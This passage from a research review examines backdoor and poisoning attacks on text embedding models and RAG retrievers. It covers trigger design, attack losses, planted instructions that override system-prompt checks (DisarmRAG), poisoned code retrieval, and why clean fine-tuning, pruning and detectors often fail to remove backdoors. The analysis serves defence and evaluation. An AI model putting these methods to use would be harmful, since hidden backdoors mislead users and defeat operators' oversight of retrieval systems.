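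These figures support the derivation for search, because the order of the scores reversed almost completely. Ranking sentence pairs is an easier test than ranking a large collection for one question, but an attacker who only wants bad results does not need an exact reversal.

The abstract reports a "97.70% success rate" for the targeted attack. This is the average of the supervised results on STS-B (97.34%) and SICK-R (98.05%). The unsupervised versions scored 91.58% and 93.81%. These scores appear to measure the similarity between triggered texts and the target sentence, not the share of triggered texts that reached the target. One passage of the paper instead defines the measure as a Spearman correlation with ratings that are all set to 5, but that correlation would be undefined because identical ratings have no order.

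If the score is a cosine, as in SimCSE, 0.977 corresponds to an angle of about 12 degrees between the triggered text and the target. This gives a rough idea of how precise the attack would be in search. If the collection contains the target sentence as a passage, another passage can outrank it only by lying within 12 degrees of the triggered question, and hence within about 25 degrees of the target (a cosine of more than 0.91). Usually only near-duplicates of the target would be that close. Some triggered questions will land further from the target than the average, but the paper does not report how widely they spread.

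The backdoor did little harm to the supervised models' performance on clean text. They scored 86.2 and 86.1 on STS-B, compared with 86.3 for clean SimCSE, and about one point higher than clean SimCSE on SICK-R. A user comparing benchmark scores could not have told them from a clean model. The unsupervised models lost 2.1 to 4.4 points.

The supervised targeted attack worked best in tests when 10 to 30% of the training examples contained the trigger. Less than 10% gave a weaker backdoor, and 50% made both the backdoor and clean performance worse.

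### Results on classification

Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers on the backdoored embeddings for six tasks. Four tasks involved telling positive opinions from negative ones, one involved separating subjective from objective sentences, and one involved identifying whether two sentences were paraphrases.

The non-targeted attack mostly reversed the classifier's labels. With the supervised model, accuracy on triggered film reviews fell from 81.9% to 32.6%, and on product reviews from 88.9% to 19.3%. With only two labels, 19.3% accuracy means the classifier mislabeled about four in five reviews, which is much worse than guessing. As with POR's opposite vectors, reversing all the signs in an embedding usually reverses the label.

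The targeted attack succeeded if a triggered text received the same label as the target sentence. The supervised model's average success rate was 91.2%, but the tasks differed a lot:

| Task | Success rate, supervised model |
|---|---|
| Opinion polarity of phrases (MPQA) | 100% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 100% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 99.9% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 98.6% |
| Product reviews (CR) | 91.7% |
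| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 57.1% |

The average obscures a near failure on SUBJ, where half of the sentences are already subjective. The SUBJ classifier had low confidence in its label for the target sentence, so small deviations from the target vector could change the label. With other target sentences, success stayed above 95% on tasks where the classifier was confident about the sentence, and fell as low as 57% where it was not. Search has no labels, so success there depends on which passages lie near the target.

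### Why the tests do not show resistance to fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues describe BadCSE as resistant to fine-tuning, but in their classification tests they froze the embedding model and trained only a small classifier on its output. A triggered text therefore produced the same vector before and after training, so the backdoor could not fade in these tests. The results measure only how the new classifiers labeled that vector.

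They also argue that the model's last four layers pay close attention to the trigger, and illustrate this with one example sentence. This helps explain how the backdoor works but does not show what would happen if further training changed those layers.

The frozen test still applies to users who run a downloaded checkpoint unchanged. If users retrain the model, evidence from related fields suggests that some backdoors would weaken. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that the success rate of a plain backdoor in a language model fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. The paper attributes this drop to a poor match between the weight changes that favour the backdoor and those that favour the clean task, and introduces triggers for which the two align better.

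*Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of image encoders, proposes an attack that suppresses the backdoor before publication and relies on the user's fine-tuning to activate it. If this worked for text embedding models, retraining a suspect checkpoint could activate a backdoor instead of removing it.

### Embedding services and copied vectors

Some organisations send their text to an online service and receive only vectors in return. In *Is Embedding-as-a-Service Safe?*, Bagwe, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a malicious provider of such a service, whose customers train their own classifiers on the vectors. The provider used BERT and RoBERTa models, and all the customers' tasks were classification.

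The encoder is again frozen in this set-up, but that does not guarantee that an attack succeeds. Across four datasets, NeuBA produced the attacker's desired label for an average of 19% of triggered texts and POR for 66%, both on BERT. BadEmd, the attack that Bagwe and colleagues propose, reached 99% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points. It adds learned inputs for each customer after observing that customer's predictions. Someone who publishes a checkpoint on a hub cannot adjust copies that others have already downloaded, so the figures for the two older attacks are a better guide to inherited backdoors.

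Providers can also use a backdoor to protect their own models. *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023) introduced EmbMarker, a watermark that works much like the targeted version of BadCSE. When a customer's text contains certain words, the service mixes a secret target vector into the result. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula:

$$e_p=\mathrm{Norm}\big((1-Q)\,e_o+Q\,w\big)$$

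Here *e<sub>o</sub>* is the original vector, *w* is the target, and "Norm" rescales the sum to length 1. *Q* rises in proportion to the number of trigger words and reaches 1 at a set maximum, such as three. With that maximum, if the original vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the target is (0, 0, 1), the result's cosine similarity with the target is 0 without trigger words, 0.45 with one, 0.89 with two and 1 with three.

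EmbMarker's watermark is a backdoor in the vectors that a provider returns. A competitor who trains a copy on these vectors also copies the watermark, which the provider can then detect by querying the copy. A backdoor can therefore pass between models through their outputs, even if they share no weights. This matters for embedding models trained to match a teacher's vectors, such as EmbeddingGemma 2. EmbMarker uses trigger words of moderate frequency because the copy learns the backdoor only if enough of its training texts contain them, so a student model would probably not inherit a backdoor tied to a rare letter string.

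### Attacks on newer embedding models

In October 2025, *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* still described research on backdoors in embedding models as at an early stage. Several recent attacks target models that people use for search. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) altered the retriever Contriever so that chosen questions fetch the attacker's instructions. This changed its results on the BEIR benchmarks by less than 1%. They also extended the attack to SimCSE and GTE. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) poisoned a version of BGE.

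*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CareAttack, which needs no trigger word. The attacker selects a batch of questions in advance and changes a small fraction of the model's weights so that each question retrieves five malicious passages. The paper tests the attack on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which is built on a language model, and BGE-M3, which is built on an older type of encoder. The edit changed 1.58% of the weights in the Qwen3 model.

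The researchers tested 100 chosen questions per dataset and counted how many of the five malicious passages appeared in the top five results. The table shows the averages for the Qwen3 model, including results after they fine-tuned the altered model on clean question-passage pairs.

| Dataset | Original model | After the attack | After clean fine-tuning | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
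| Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.93 | 4.80 | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.84 | 4.29 | 81% |
| HotpotQA | 4.72 | 5.00 | 4.96 | 86% |

The HotpotQA result is weak evidence of the attack's effect, because the original model already retrieved nearly all the malicious passages. On MS MARCO and Natural Questions, the attack greatly increased the number of malicious passages retrieved. For other questions, the average number of correct passages in the top five changed by at most 0.021, although gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in that average.

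The fine-tuning test has a weakness similar to BadCSE's. Liu and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to selected parts of the network. They placed these additions in the attention layers, but the attack had altered other weights in the last three layers. The clean training left those altered weights unchanged. It did change how the model processed text, so the test is harder for the attack to survive than one with a fully frozen encoder. Training all the weights could remove more of the attack.

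## Experiments that put a backdoored checkpoint into a search pipeline

A backdoored retriever harms users only if the language model that reads its results gives worse answers. The model might ignore an irrelevant passage, search again, or answer from what it learned in training. Four studies tested this by running a compromised retriever inside a complete system and scoring the final output. Three of them also planted text in the searched collection, while the fourth, *Backdoor in the Loop* by Xu and colleagues, changed only the checkpoint.

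### A search agent with one compromised part

Xu and colleagues studied a search agent, a language model that decides what to search for and when to stop. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a small open model from Alibaba), searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia and used the passages it received to write its next query. The researchers asked it 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and changed only the retriever between runs.

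The experiments used two poisoned retrievers, Contriever and a version of E5 adapted to search agents. In the main attacks, each training set contained 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones, or 9% of the total. The three triggers tested were the words "author" and "how" and the symbol "##".

In this system, a trigger in the user's question always reaches the retriever, because the software puts the original question in front of every query the agent writes. If a visitor asks the museum's agent, "When was the author of your guidebook born?", the agent might search for "museum guidebook writer" and then for that person's birth date. The retriever receives the word "author" both times. Xu and colleagues did not test a system that passes on only the agent's query, which could omit the trigger or contain one that the user never typed.

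To hide evidence or promote a document, they trained the retriever with a version of InfoNCE in which the attacker's choice replaces the correct passage:

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda L_{\text{attack}},\qquad L_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{e^{s(x_t,d_t)/\tau}}{\sum_{d\in C_t}e^{s(x_t,d)/\tau}}$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the text the retriever receives in the *t*-th search for a triggered question, *d<sub>t</sub>* is the passage the attacker wants ranked first, and *C<sub>t</sub>* is the set of candidate passages. *s* measures similarity, and τ is the temperature. *L*<sub>clean</sub> is the ordinary retrieval training loss, and λ sets how much weight the attack gets. The sum covers every search for a question, so the model also learns to return the attacker's passage for later queries. The attacker cannot see those queries in the victim's system, but can collect similar ones by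 running another agent.

### Hiding useful evidence

For this goal, the attacker chooses passages that the original model ranks lowest. The table shows F1 scores for the trigger "author".

| Questions | Retriever | Original, clean questions | Backdoored, clean questions | Backdoored, triggered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 |
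| TriviaQA | E5 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 |

The other two triggers gave similar results. Across all combinations, the trigger lowered F1 by 19 to 31 points, and further training on clean data barely reduced the drop. On clean questions, F1 differed from the original retriever's by less than two points.

Even when trivia questions contained the trigger, the agent answered many of them correctly, probably because it had learned the answers in training. Its accuracy fell more on HotpotQA's multi-document questions.

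Xu and colleagues inserted the trigger into questions where it did not belong, but did not report how the original retriever performed on those altered questions. An out-of-place "author" might worsen a clean model's retrieval too, so the backdoor may not have caused all of the loss.

A smaller test avoids this problem by using questions that already contained "author", such as "Who is the author of …?". Both versions of each retriever received the same 90 unaltered questions per dataset. On HotpotQA, F1 fell from 56.4 to 21.7 with E5 and from 55.8 to 24.9 with Contriever. With E5, the number of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 39 to 11. On TriviaQA, F1 fell by 16 and 14 points, though with only 90 questions the true losses could easily be several points larger or smaller.

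The word "author" appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue, another collection of multi-step questions. At those rates, a system that answers 10,000 questions a day would receive 80 to 300 questions containing the trigger word from ordinary users.

Such a rare trigger is hard to notice in a quality test. If eight of 1,000 trivia questions each lose 16 points of F1, the average falls by only 0.13 points. A common trigger word like "how" would affect more users but would also be easier to detect. If it appeared in 10% of a benchmark's questions and each of those lost 25 points, the average would fall by 2.5 points.

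### Returning one existing document

In the second attack, every question containing "author" should retrieve the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral, which was already in the collection.

For 99.8 to 100% of triggered questions, the article appeared among the top three passages in every search. It ranked first in over 99.7% of searches. The original retrievers never returned it for these questions. The backdoored retrievers also returned it for 1.8 to 2.7% of questions without an inserted trigger, perhaps because some of those questions, or the agent's own queries, already contained the trigger word.

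Answer quality fell about as much as when the attack hid evidence. With E5 on HotpotQA, F1 was 57.0 on clean questions and 28.1 on triggered ones. The article takes only one of the three places, so the other two must often have gone to unhelpful passages. This would follow if the trigger moves the question's vector close to the article's, because the next-closest passages would then be about subjects similar to the article's.

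Some wrong answers appear to come from the article itself. For example, the article mentions Leonardo da Vinci, and the agent gave his name when asked about the helicopter that carries the US president. Xu and colleagues selected such examples to illustrate the effect and did not count how often it occurred. The examples come from a version of the model they had processed further to make the backdoor harder to detect.

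Someone might use this attack to get a particular page seen, such as a product description or a disputed research paper. The experiment shows that the retriever can repeatedly return such a page to the agent. The cathedral article was irrelevant to nearly all the questions, so the results do not measure how often an agent would repeat a persuasive claim from a relevant page.

### Prolonging the search

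The third attack is designed to make the agent search more often, which uses more of the operator's time and money. Xu and colleagues trained a separate judge model to estimate how strongly a passage is associated with the end of a search. They then trained the retriever to return passages with suitable judge scores when the trigger was present. They built low-, medium- and high-intensity versions, using different passages and amounts of training. The table compares the high-intensity version's results on clean and triggered questions.

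| Measure | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average searches per question | 2.23 | 3.97 | 1.52 | 2.85 |
| Average text processed, in tokens | 1,482 | 2,683 | 1,034 | 1,931 |
| F1 | 54.8 | 25.9 | 80.8 | 56.9 |

The number of searches rose by 78% on HotpotQA and 88% on TriviaQA. Average completion time rose by 80% and 126%, respectively, but the researchers measured it while the system processed many questions at once, so a single user's wait could change by a different amount.

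Missing evidence may explain much of the extra searching. The cathedral attack was not designed to prolong the search, yet with E5 it raised the number of searches by 35% on HotpotQA and 58% on TriviaQA, in a test that allowed at most five searches per question. Searches also became 16 to 25% longer with the low-intensity version, even though it used passages that the judge associated with stopping. The high-intensity version used more than twice as many attack examples as the others and was trained for longer, so the results do not show how much the judge contributed.

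The financial damage would also be limited if only ordinary users activated the trigger. If 3% of questions contain it and each of those uses 81% more text, total text use rises by about 2.4%. An attacker could deliberately send many triggered questions, but each would cost the operator only about twice as much as a normal question. Wrong answers seem more serious than the added cost.

### Three attacks that rely on planted text

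In the other three studies, the attacker has more control over the answer but must also get text into the victim's collection. DisarmRAG, by Dai and colleagues, makes chosen questions retrieve an instruction to the language model, while CareAttack, by Liu and colleagues, makes them retrieve false passages. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes VenomRACG, an attack on programming assistants that look up example code before writing their own.

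| Attack | What activates it | What the attacker planted in the tests | Result | Result without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisarmRAG | 25 chosen questions | An instruction and several false passages per question | The attacker's answer to 78–83% of the questions | 43–59% with other planted text |
| CareAttack | 100 chosen questions | Five false passages per question | The attacker's answer to 93–98% of the questions | 47–94% with the same passages |
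| VenomRACG | A common word: "given", "file" or "get" | Ten pieces of vulnerable code | Vulnerable code in 29–41% of outputs | 18% with nothing planted |

The CareAttack figures are for the language model Mistral-7B, and the VenomRACG figures are for GPT-4o. Results in different rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and definitions of success differ.

#### DisarmRAG

Many system prompts include instructions to check the retrieved passages or use the language model's own knowledge. When Dai and colleagues added such instructions, the average success rate of earlier attacks that only plant text fell from 82.3% to 22.3%. Their attack, DisarmRAG, counters these instructions by planting an instruction to rely only on the retrieved text. An ordinary retriever would not return the planted instruction, because its wording is unrelated to the user's question.

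The altered retriever closes this gap mainly by changing how it encodes the planted instruction. Its training loss penalises any movement of the chosen question's vector, but lets the instruction's vector move towards it. When the victim builds the index with the altered model, they unknowingly place the instruction's vector close to the question's. This helps explain why rewording the question gave little protection. Reworded questions have similar vectors, and they still retrieved the instruction at least 99% of the time. The attacker's answer appeared in 81 to 85% of those cases.

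On Natural Questions, DisarmRAG succeeded 80 to 95% of the time with six language models, while planted text alone succeeded at most 48% of the time. Dai and colleagues produced these results by editing a fresh copy of the retriever for each of 100 questions, but someone who publishes a single checkpoint would need to edit it for all the chosen questions. When the researchers edited one model for 25 questions, the attack succeeded 78% of the time on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 83% on MS MARCO. Recall on ordinary questions fell by 3.3 to 3.6 percentage points.

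The edit was also easier to detect in some models than in others. Editing for one question hardly affected Contriever, but it lowered the recall of GTE, a more capable retriever, from 87.0% to 83.4%. Someone who compared the edited GTE with the original might notice the difference.

TrustRAG, a defence that groups and filters retrieved passages, reduced DisarmRAG's average success to 22%. Success rose to 72% after the researchers adapted the instruction to get past TrustRAG.

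#### CareAttack

CareAttack can promote passages already in the collection, but Liu and colleagues planted the passages in their tests. They compared three conditions: a clean collection, planted passages with the original retriever, and planted passages with the altered retriever. This separates the effect of altering the retriever from the effect of the false text. The table shows how often two language models gave the attacker's answer.

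| Dataset | Language model | Clean collection | Planted, original retriever | Planted, altered retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | LLaMA-7B | 6% | 76% | 81% |
| HotpotQA | Mistral-7B | 7% | 94% | 96% |
| MS MARCO | LLaMA-7B | 5% | 29% | 78% |
| MS MARCO | Mistral-7B | 3% | 47% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA-7B | 4% | 62% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 3% | 73% | 98% |

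The backdoored retriever made a large difference on MS MARCO, where the original retriever often missed the planted false passages. On HotpotQA, the false passages alone caused nearly all the damage.

An attacker who can plant text can also improve its ranking without altering the retriever. PoisonedRAG, an earlier method, does this by changing the wording of the planted passages. With the unaltered Qwen3 retriever on MS MARCO, it put an average of 4.1 to 4.3 of its five passages in the top five, compared with 4.8 for CareAttack. The main advantage of altering the retriever is that the planted text can read naturally, whereas a filter may flag PoisonedRAG's additions.

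Both language models in this test are early models from 2023, and Liu and colleagues did not report telling them to check the passages. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction would considerably lower the attack's success rate. The attack takes little computing. Editing the Qwen3 retriever for 100 questions took about 36 minutes on one GPU.

#### VenomRACG

In the code-generation attack, the backdoored retriever associates a common word in the question, such as "file", with a rare word that the attacker inserts into planted code as a variable name. A question containing "file" then tends to retrieve the planted code. This resembles the effect derived for BadCSE, in which a triggered question and a triggered passage get nearly the same vector.

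Each of the three common trigger words appears in 6 to 8% of the test questions. Li and colleagues planted ten pieces of vulnerable code in a collection of about 22,000, and at least one of them appeared in the top five results for 37 to 51% of triggered questions. With two older attacks on code search, this happened for at most 4%. On questions without a trigger, the backdoored retriever ranked the correct code slightly higher than the clean one did, so a quality test would not have exposed it.

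The attack did not require access to the victim's collection. Li and colleagues compared an attacker who used that collection to choose vulnerable code with one who used other public code. The attacker without access got planted code into the top five results more often for "given" (51% of questions against 37%) and "get" (42% against 39%), but less often for "file" (39% against 50%). The paper's introduction attributes its best result, 51.29%, to the attacker with access, but the results table lists it for the attacker without it.

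The effect on the generated code is harder to measure. With no attack, GPT-4o produced vulnerable code for 17.6% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 for 7.6%, according to an automated judge. With VenomRACG, the rates were 29 to 41% for GPT-4o and 24 to 42% for DeepSeek-R1.

The comparison with no attack probably exaggerates the increase. BadCode, an older attack, got planted code into the top ten for at most 4% of questions, yet DeepSeek-R1's vulnerability rate rose to between 18 and 23%. Planted code can explain only a small part of that rise, so the rest must have another cause, such as changes to the other code that the retriever returned or differences between the questions in the two tests. With BadCode as the baseline, VenomRACG's ten pieces of code still add a substantial 4 to 21 percentage points across both language models.

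### Would developers download an altered retriever?

All four attacks require someone to adopt the attacker's checkpoint. Dai and colleagues give the most detailed argument that this is realistic. They cite a vendor's estimate that about 15% of enterprise AI projects rely on open-source repositories on Hugging Face, and an analysis in which text encoders made up over 45% of the hub's model downloads. Neither figure separates well-known developers' original models from strangers' altered copies, so they are weak evidence of how likely people are to adopt an altered copy.

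Their evidence on derivatives is more relevant. They counted more than 355 fine-tuned and 67 compressed versions of BGE-M3, a popular multilingual embedding model, and at least 161 third-party variants of multilingual E5. Many serve needs that the original may not meet as well, such as search in Korean or in Spanish legal texts. The researchers list download counts for eight BGE-M3 derivatives:

| Derivative of BGE-M3 | Downloads |
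|---|---|
| Korean | 85,492 |
| Spanish, legal | 75,808 |
| Spanish, legal questions and answers | 75,480 |
| English, legal | 12,800 |
| General, compressed | 12,330 |
| French, compressed | 5,229 |
| General, fine-tuned | 913 |
| General, compressed (another format) | 75 |

These models show that a lesser-known publisher can reach tens of thousands of downloads by serving a specialised need, though nothing suggests that any of them is malicious. An attacker could try the same strategy, and might offer a real improvement along with the backdoor, as in the BadCSE scenario.

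The list does not show how likely this is to succeed. Dai and colleagues chose the eight models as representative examples. The top three account for 88% of the downloads, and two of the eight have fewer than 1,000. One organisation can also download the same model many times, and a download does not mean that anyone used the model in a working product.

This argument centres on BGE-M3, but Dai and colleagues tested DisarmRAG only on other retrievers. Liu and colleagues did test CareAttack on BGE-M3, and it raised the average number of planted passages in the model's top five results on MS MARCO from 2.4 to 4.9. An attacker can therefore make this kind of targeted alteration to BGE-M3, but neither study tested whether developers would choose the altered version.

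### Which systems each attack can reach

Which organisations are exposed to an attack depends on whether it needs planted text and on what the attacker knows about the collection. The attacker in Xu and colleagues' study adds nothing to the collection but uses knowledge of its contents to choose training passages. DisarmRAG's attacker cannot see the existing documents but must be able to add new ones.

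| Type of collection | Can outsiders add text? | Can outsiders read it? | Attacks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages or public code | Yes | Yes | All four, depending on the content |
| Customer emails or support tickets | Yes | No | DisarmRAG, and possibly CareAttack |
| Published papers or official manuals | No | Yes | *Backdoor in the Loop*, and possibly CareAttack with existing passages |
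| Private company documents | No | No | Possibly the attack that hides evidence |

Controlling which documents enter a curated public collection does not remove the risk from a backdoored checkpoint. Even if a library of official manuals contains no false statements, the retriever could fail to return the right manual or keep returning an irrelevant one. The attacker cannot make the system state an arbitrary falsehood this way, because every retrieved passage is genuine. But the language model can still produce a wrong answer from a genuine passage, as the Leonardo da Vinci answers show.

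The risk to private collections is less certain. An attacker who has never seen the documents cannot choose a specific one to promote, but might still be able to hide useful passages, because that only requires moving the question's vector away from them. Xu and colleagues tested their attacks on Wikipedia and chose training passages with knowledge of the collection, so their results do not establish whether the attacks would also work on documents the attacker has not seen.

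Systems that index text from outsiders are exposed to the widest range of attacks, and they are vulnerable even when the retriever is clean. In Liu and colleagues' tests, planted passages alone produced the attacker's answer 29 to 94% of the time. Replacing a suspect model would remove the backdoor but not the planted text, so operators of such a system would also have to check its documents.

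## Tests of whether further retrieval training removes the backdoor

Fine-tuning a downloaded retriever on an organisation's own documents may not remove a backdoor. In the most direct test so far, Xu and colleagues retrained a backdoored retriever on 27,500 clean text pairs, and the answers to triggered questions stayed as bad as before. Many backdoors in image encoders do fade with further training, however, and so did POR when the downloader had enough labelled reviews. The results probably differ because the training changed some models more than others.

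### What clean training does to a trigger

The contrastive loss compares a question with its matching passage and with the other candidates in the batch. If we ignore the rescaling of vectors to length 1, training pulls the question's vector *q* in this direction:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(p_{+}-\sum_{j}w_j\,p_j\Big)$$

Here *p*<sub>+</sub> is the matching passage's vector and τ is the temperature. The sum covers all candidates, including the matching one, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is candidate *j*'s share of the total. When the matching passage's share is close to 1, the two terms nearly cancel and the question's vector hardly moves.

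In the museum example at τ = 0.01, the clean question about Sundays leaves almost nothing to correct. Suppose a trigger changes the question's vector to (0.6, 0, 0.8). The ticket prices then score 0.96 and the opening hours 0.36, so the penalty is (0.96 − 0.36) / 0.01 = 60. The pull on the vector is about (−20, 80, −60), away from the ticket prices and towards the opening hours.

Clean training pairs directly correct the backdoor only when they contain the trigger, but each pair that does is a strong correction. If the trigger is a rare letter string, an organisation's own data may never contain it. A more common word such as "author", which appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions, turns up about twice in a batch of 256.

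Rare triggers also have an advantage in the table where BERT and similar models look up each token's starting vector, because the loss sends no gradient to the entry of a token that is absent from the batch. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) describes a defence that targets suspicious entries in this table. The defence greatly reduced the success of four attacks on text classifiers, including two that use writing style or sentence structure as the trigger. Other backdoors, such as POR, are in the layers above the table, where every clean batch changes the weights.

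A backdoor can also fade because all texts pass through the same layers, so training on clean text shifts the vectors of triggered texts too. The loss does not move these vectors towards the right passage, but a large enough shift can still break the link between the trigger and its target. The loss also pushes non-matching passages apart, so a different one can end up closest to the attacker's target.

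On this reasoning, a backdoor should last longest if its trigger is rare and the user trains briefly, at a low learning rate, on text the model already handles well. It should also last longer if the user trains only small adapters and leaves the original weights fixed.

### Retraining a backdoored retriever on clean pairs

Xu and colleagues tested the E5 retriever that hides useful evidence when a question contains "author". They trained it for up to 30 passes over the clean pairs, saved a checkpoint every five passes and re-encoded Wikipedia with each one. They also tried pruning and overwriting. The table shows F1 scores, and each "after" row uses the checkpoint that did best on triggered questions.

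| Retriever | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-hiding backdoor, untreated | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| After clean training | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
| After pruning and clean training | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |
| Backdoor in the overwriting test, untreated | 57.04 | 28.07 | 71.15 | 48.67 |
| After overwriting with mismatched documents | 53.64 | 27.54 | 70.64 | 47.72 |
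| After overwriting with a single document | 55.96 | 25.99 | 70.99 | 47.97 |

On HotpotQA, the best result of clean training came after five passes and was 0.16 points below the untreated model. Longer training did not help. On TriviaQA, the best checkpoint gained 0.79 points, compared with a 25.6-point gap between clean and triggered questions. With 1,000 questions per dataset, differences of less than one point could be due to chance.

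The defender trained much longer than the attacker, who made only two passes over a slightly larger dataset. At 256 pairs per update, the defender's five passes take about 540 updates and 30 passes take about 3,200. This fits the gradient argument, because the attacker's loss included thousands of triggered questions, while the defender's included them only by accident.

Even so, the result is surprising for a word as common as "author". If the clean pairs contained it as often as TriviaQA and MuSiQue questions do, each training pass included 220 to 825 questions that contained the trigger and were paired with a correct passage. Xu and colleagues do not report the actual number. The model may also have memorised the right passages for those questions without unlearning the trigger, which is more likely when training repeats the same data many times.

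After retraining, the researchers tested only questions with the word "author" inserted, not questions that naturally contain it, so we do not know whether ordinary users would have seen an improvement.

The choice of clean data probably favoured the attacker too. The attacker's training set also had 27,500 clean pairs, apparently from the same published collection, but the paper does not specify whether they were the same pairs. If they were, the model had already learned to rank them correctly while learning the backdoor, so most of them would have produced only small updates during retraining.

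A company that trains on its own support tickets or legal files would use text less like the model's earlier training data, which should change the weights more. Work on language-model agents offers some support for this. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), 3,100 more updates on the same 5,000 clean examples lowered a backdoor's success rate only from 20% to 17%. The paper concludes that training can further reduce what is left of the backdoor, but that repeating the original data does not eliminate it. POR also withstood repeated training on old data better than training on new data.

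### Pruning and overwriting

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, which may remove those that the backdoor needs. Xu and colleagues pruned the smallest 30% of the weights in the retriever's linear layers and kept them at zero during the clean training that followed. Retrieval for triggered questions was no better than with clean training alone.

A weight's size is a crude guide to whether it matters for a backdoor. Another method, fine-pruning, removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that a backdoor uses parts that ordinary inputs do not need. Xu and colleagues did not test fine-pruning, so their result does not rule it out.

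In the overwriting defence, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to unlearn it. The defender hopes that the unknown backdoor depends on the same weights and disappears too. Xu and colleagues adapted this idea from a defence for image classifiers. They linked the defender's trigger to many mismatched documents in one version and to a single document in the other. The starting scores match those of the backdoor that promotes the Pavia Cathedral article.

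The defender's own backdoor behaved as planned. In the single-document version, the chosen document won on 100% of 512 training pairs after planting and 0% after unlearning. But the original backdoor survived, and triggered F1 was below its starting value at every checkpoint. Removing one backdoor therefore doesn't prove that another is gone. Neither does a reassuring result from a backdoor detector, because Xu and colleagues found that detectors can be misled while the backdoor still works.

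### Why backdoors in image encoders fade

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* that later updates gradually erase the backdoor, because the user's data do not contain the trigger and so never reinforce the backdoor. The gradient argument draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In the paper's tests on Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs, the success rate of an image version of NeuBA fell from 97.33% after the second pass of fine-tuning to 46.32% after the twelfth.

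Both accounts can be right, because training on clean data without the trigger neither corrects nor maintains the backdoor. Its survival therefore depends on how far the weights move for other reasons. After 20 passes, NeuBA's success rate across six tasks was 3 to 14% with the ResNet-18 encoder and 56 to 82% with ViT, which was trained at one tenth the learning rate. The architecture may matter as much as the learning rate, since a third encoder, VGG, was trained at the higher rate and ended at 49 to 64%.

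The same researchers propose an attack, TransTroj, that is meant to avoid forgetting. The attacker picks a class of images, such as dogs, and adjusts the trigger until even an unaltered encoder treats a triggered image much like a dog. Formally, the similarity *d* between the two vectors must exceed a threshold:

$$d\big(F(x\oplus t),\,F(x_t)\big)>\epsilon$$

*F* is the clean encoder, *x* ⊕ *t* is an image with the trigger added, and *x<sub>t</sub>* is an ordinary image of the chosen class. The attacker then trains the encoder to bring the vectors for these two images even closer. If the user's data include dogs, fine-tuning preserves the encoder's response to dogs, which the backdoor depends on.

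The TransTroj backdoor barely faded during fine-tuning. In the least stable case, attack success fell from 99.71% after the first pass to 98.68% after the twentieth. Resetting the last four convolutional layers to random values before fine-tuning cut attack success from 99.73% to 32.92%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.33% to 79.49%. Fine-pruning was a worse defence, since with half the channels removed, the attack still succeeded 89.59% of the time and clean accuracy was down to 76.73%.

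These numbers do not transfer directly to text. TransTroj's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, which the attacker can adjust in much smaller steps than the words of a sentence allow. The users in these tests also trained classifiers, not retrievers. Clean training should still be able to preserve a text backdoor that depends on features also used for the clean data.

### Image encoders trained with a contrastive loss

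Contrastive backdoors may be harder to remove than those in ordinary classifiers. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared the two on images in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images dropped faster than the loss on clean ones, and the poisoned images formed a separate cluster of vectors. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at similar rates, and the poisoned images overlapped with clean images of the target class. Defences that look for a separate group of poisoned examples therefore tended to fail.

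CLIP, which learns to give images and their captions similar vectors, is the closest image model to a dense retriever. *CleanCLIP* (2023) weakened several backdoors in CLIP by adding a self-supervised loss to its contrastive fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning of the image encoder on clean, labelled data could also erase them, which the paper attributes to the encoder adapting to the new data. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) later found that existing cleaning methods for CLIP failed against simple structured triggers. Its fine-tuning method removed these backdoors while largely preserving performance, even with only synthetic image-caption pairs as training data.

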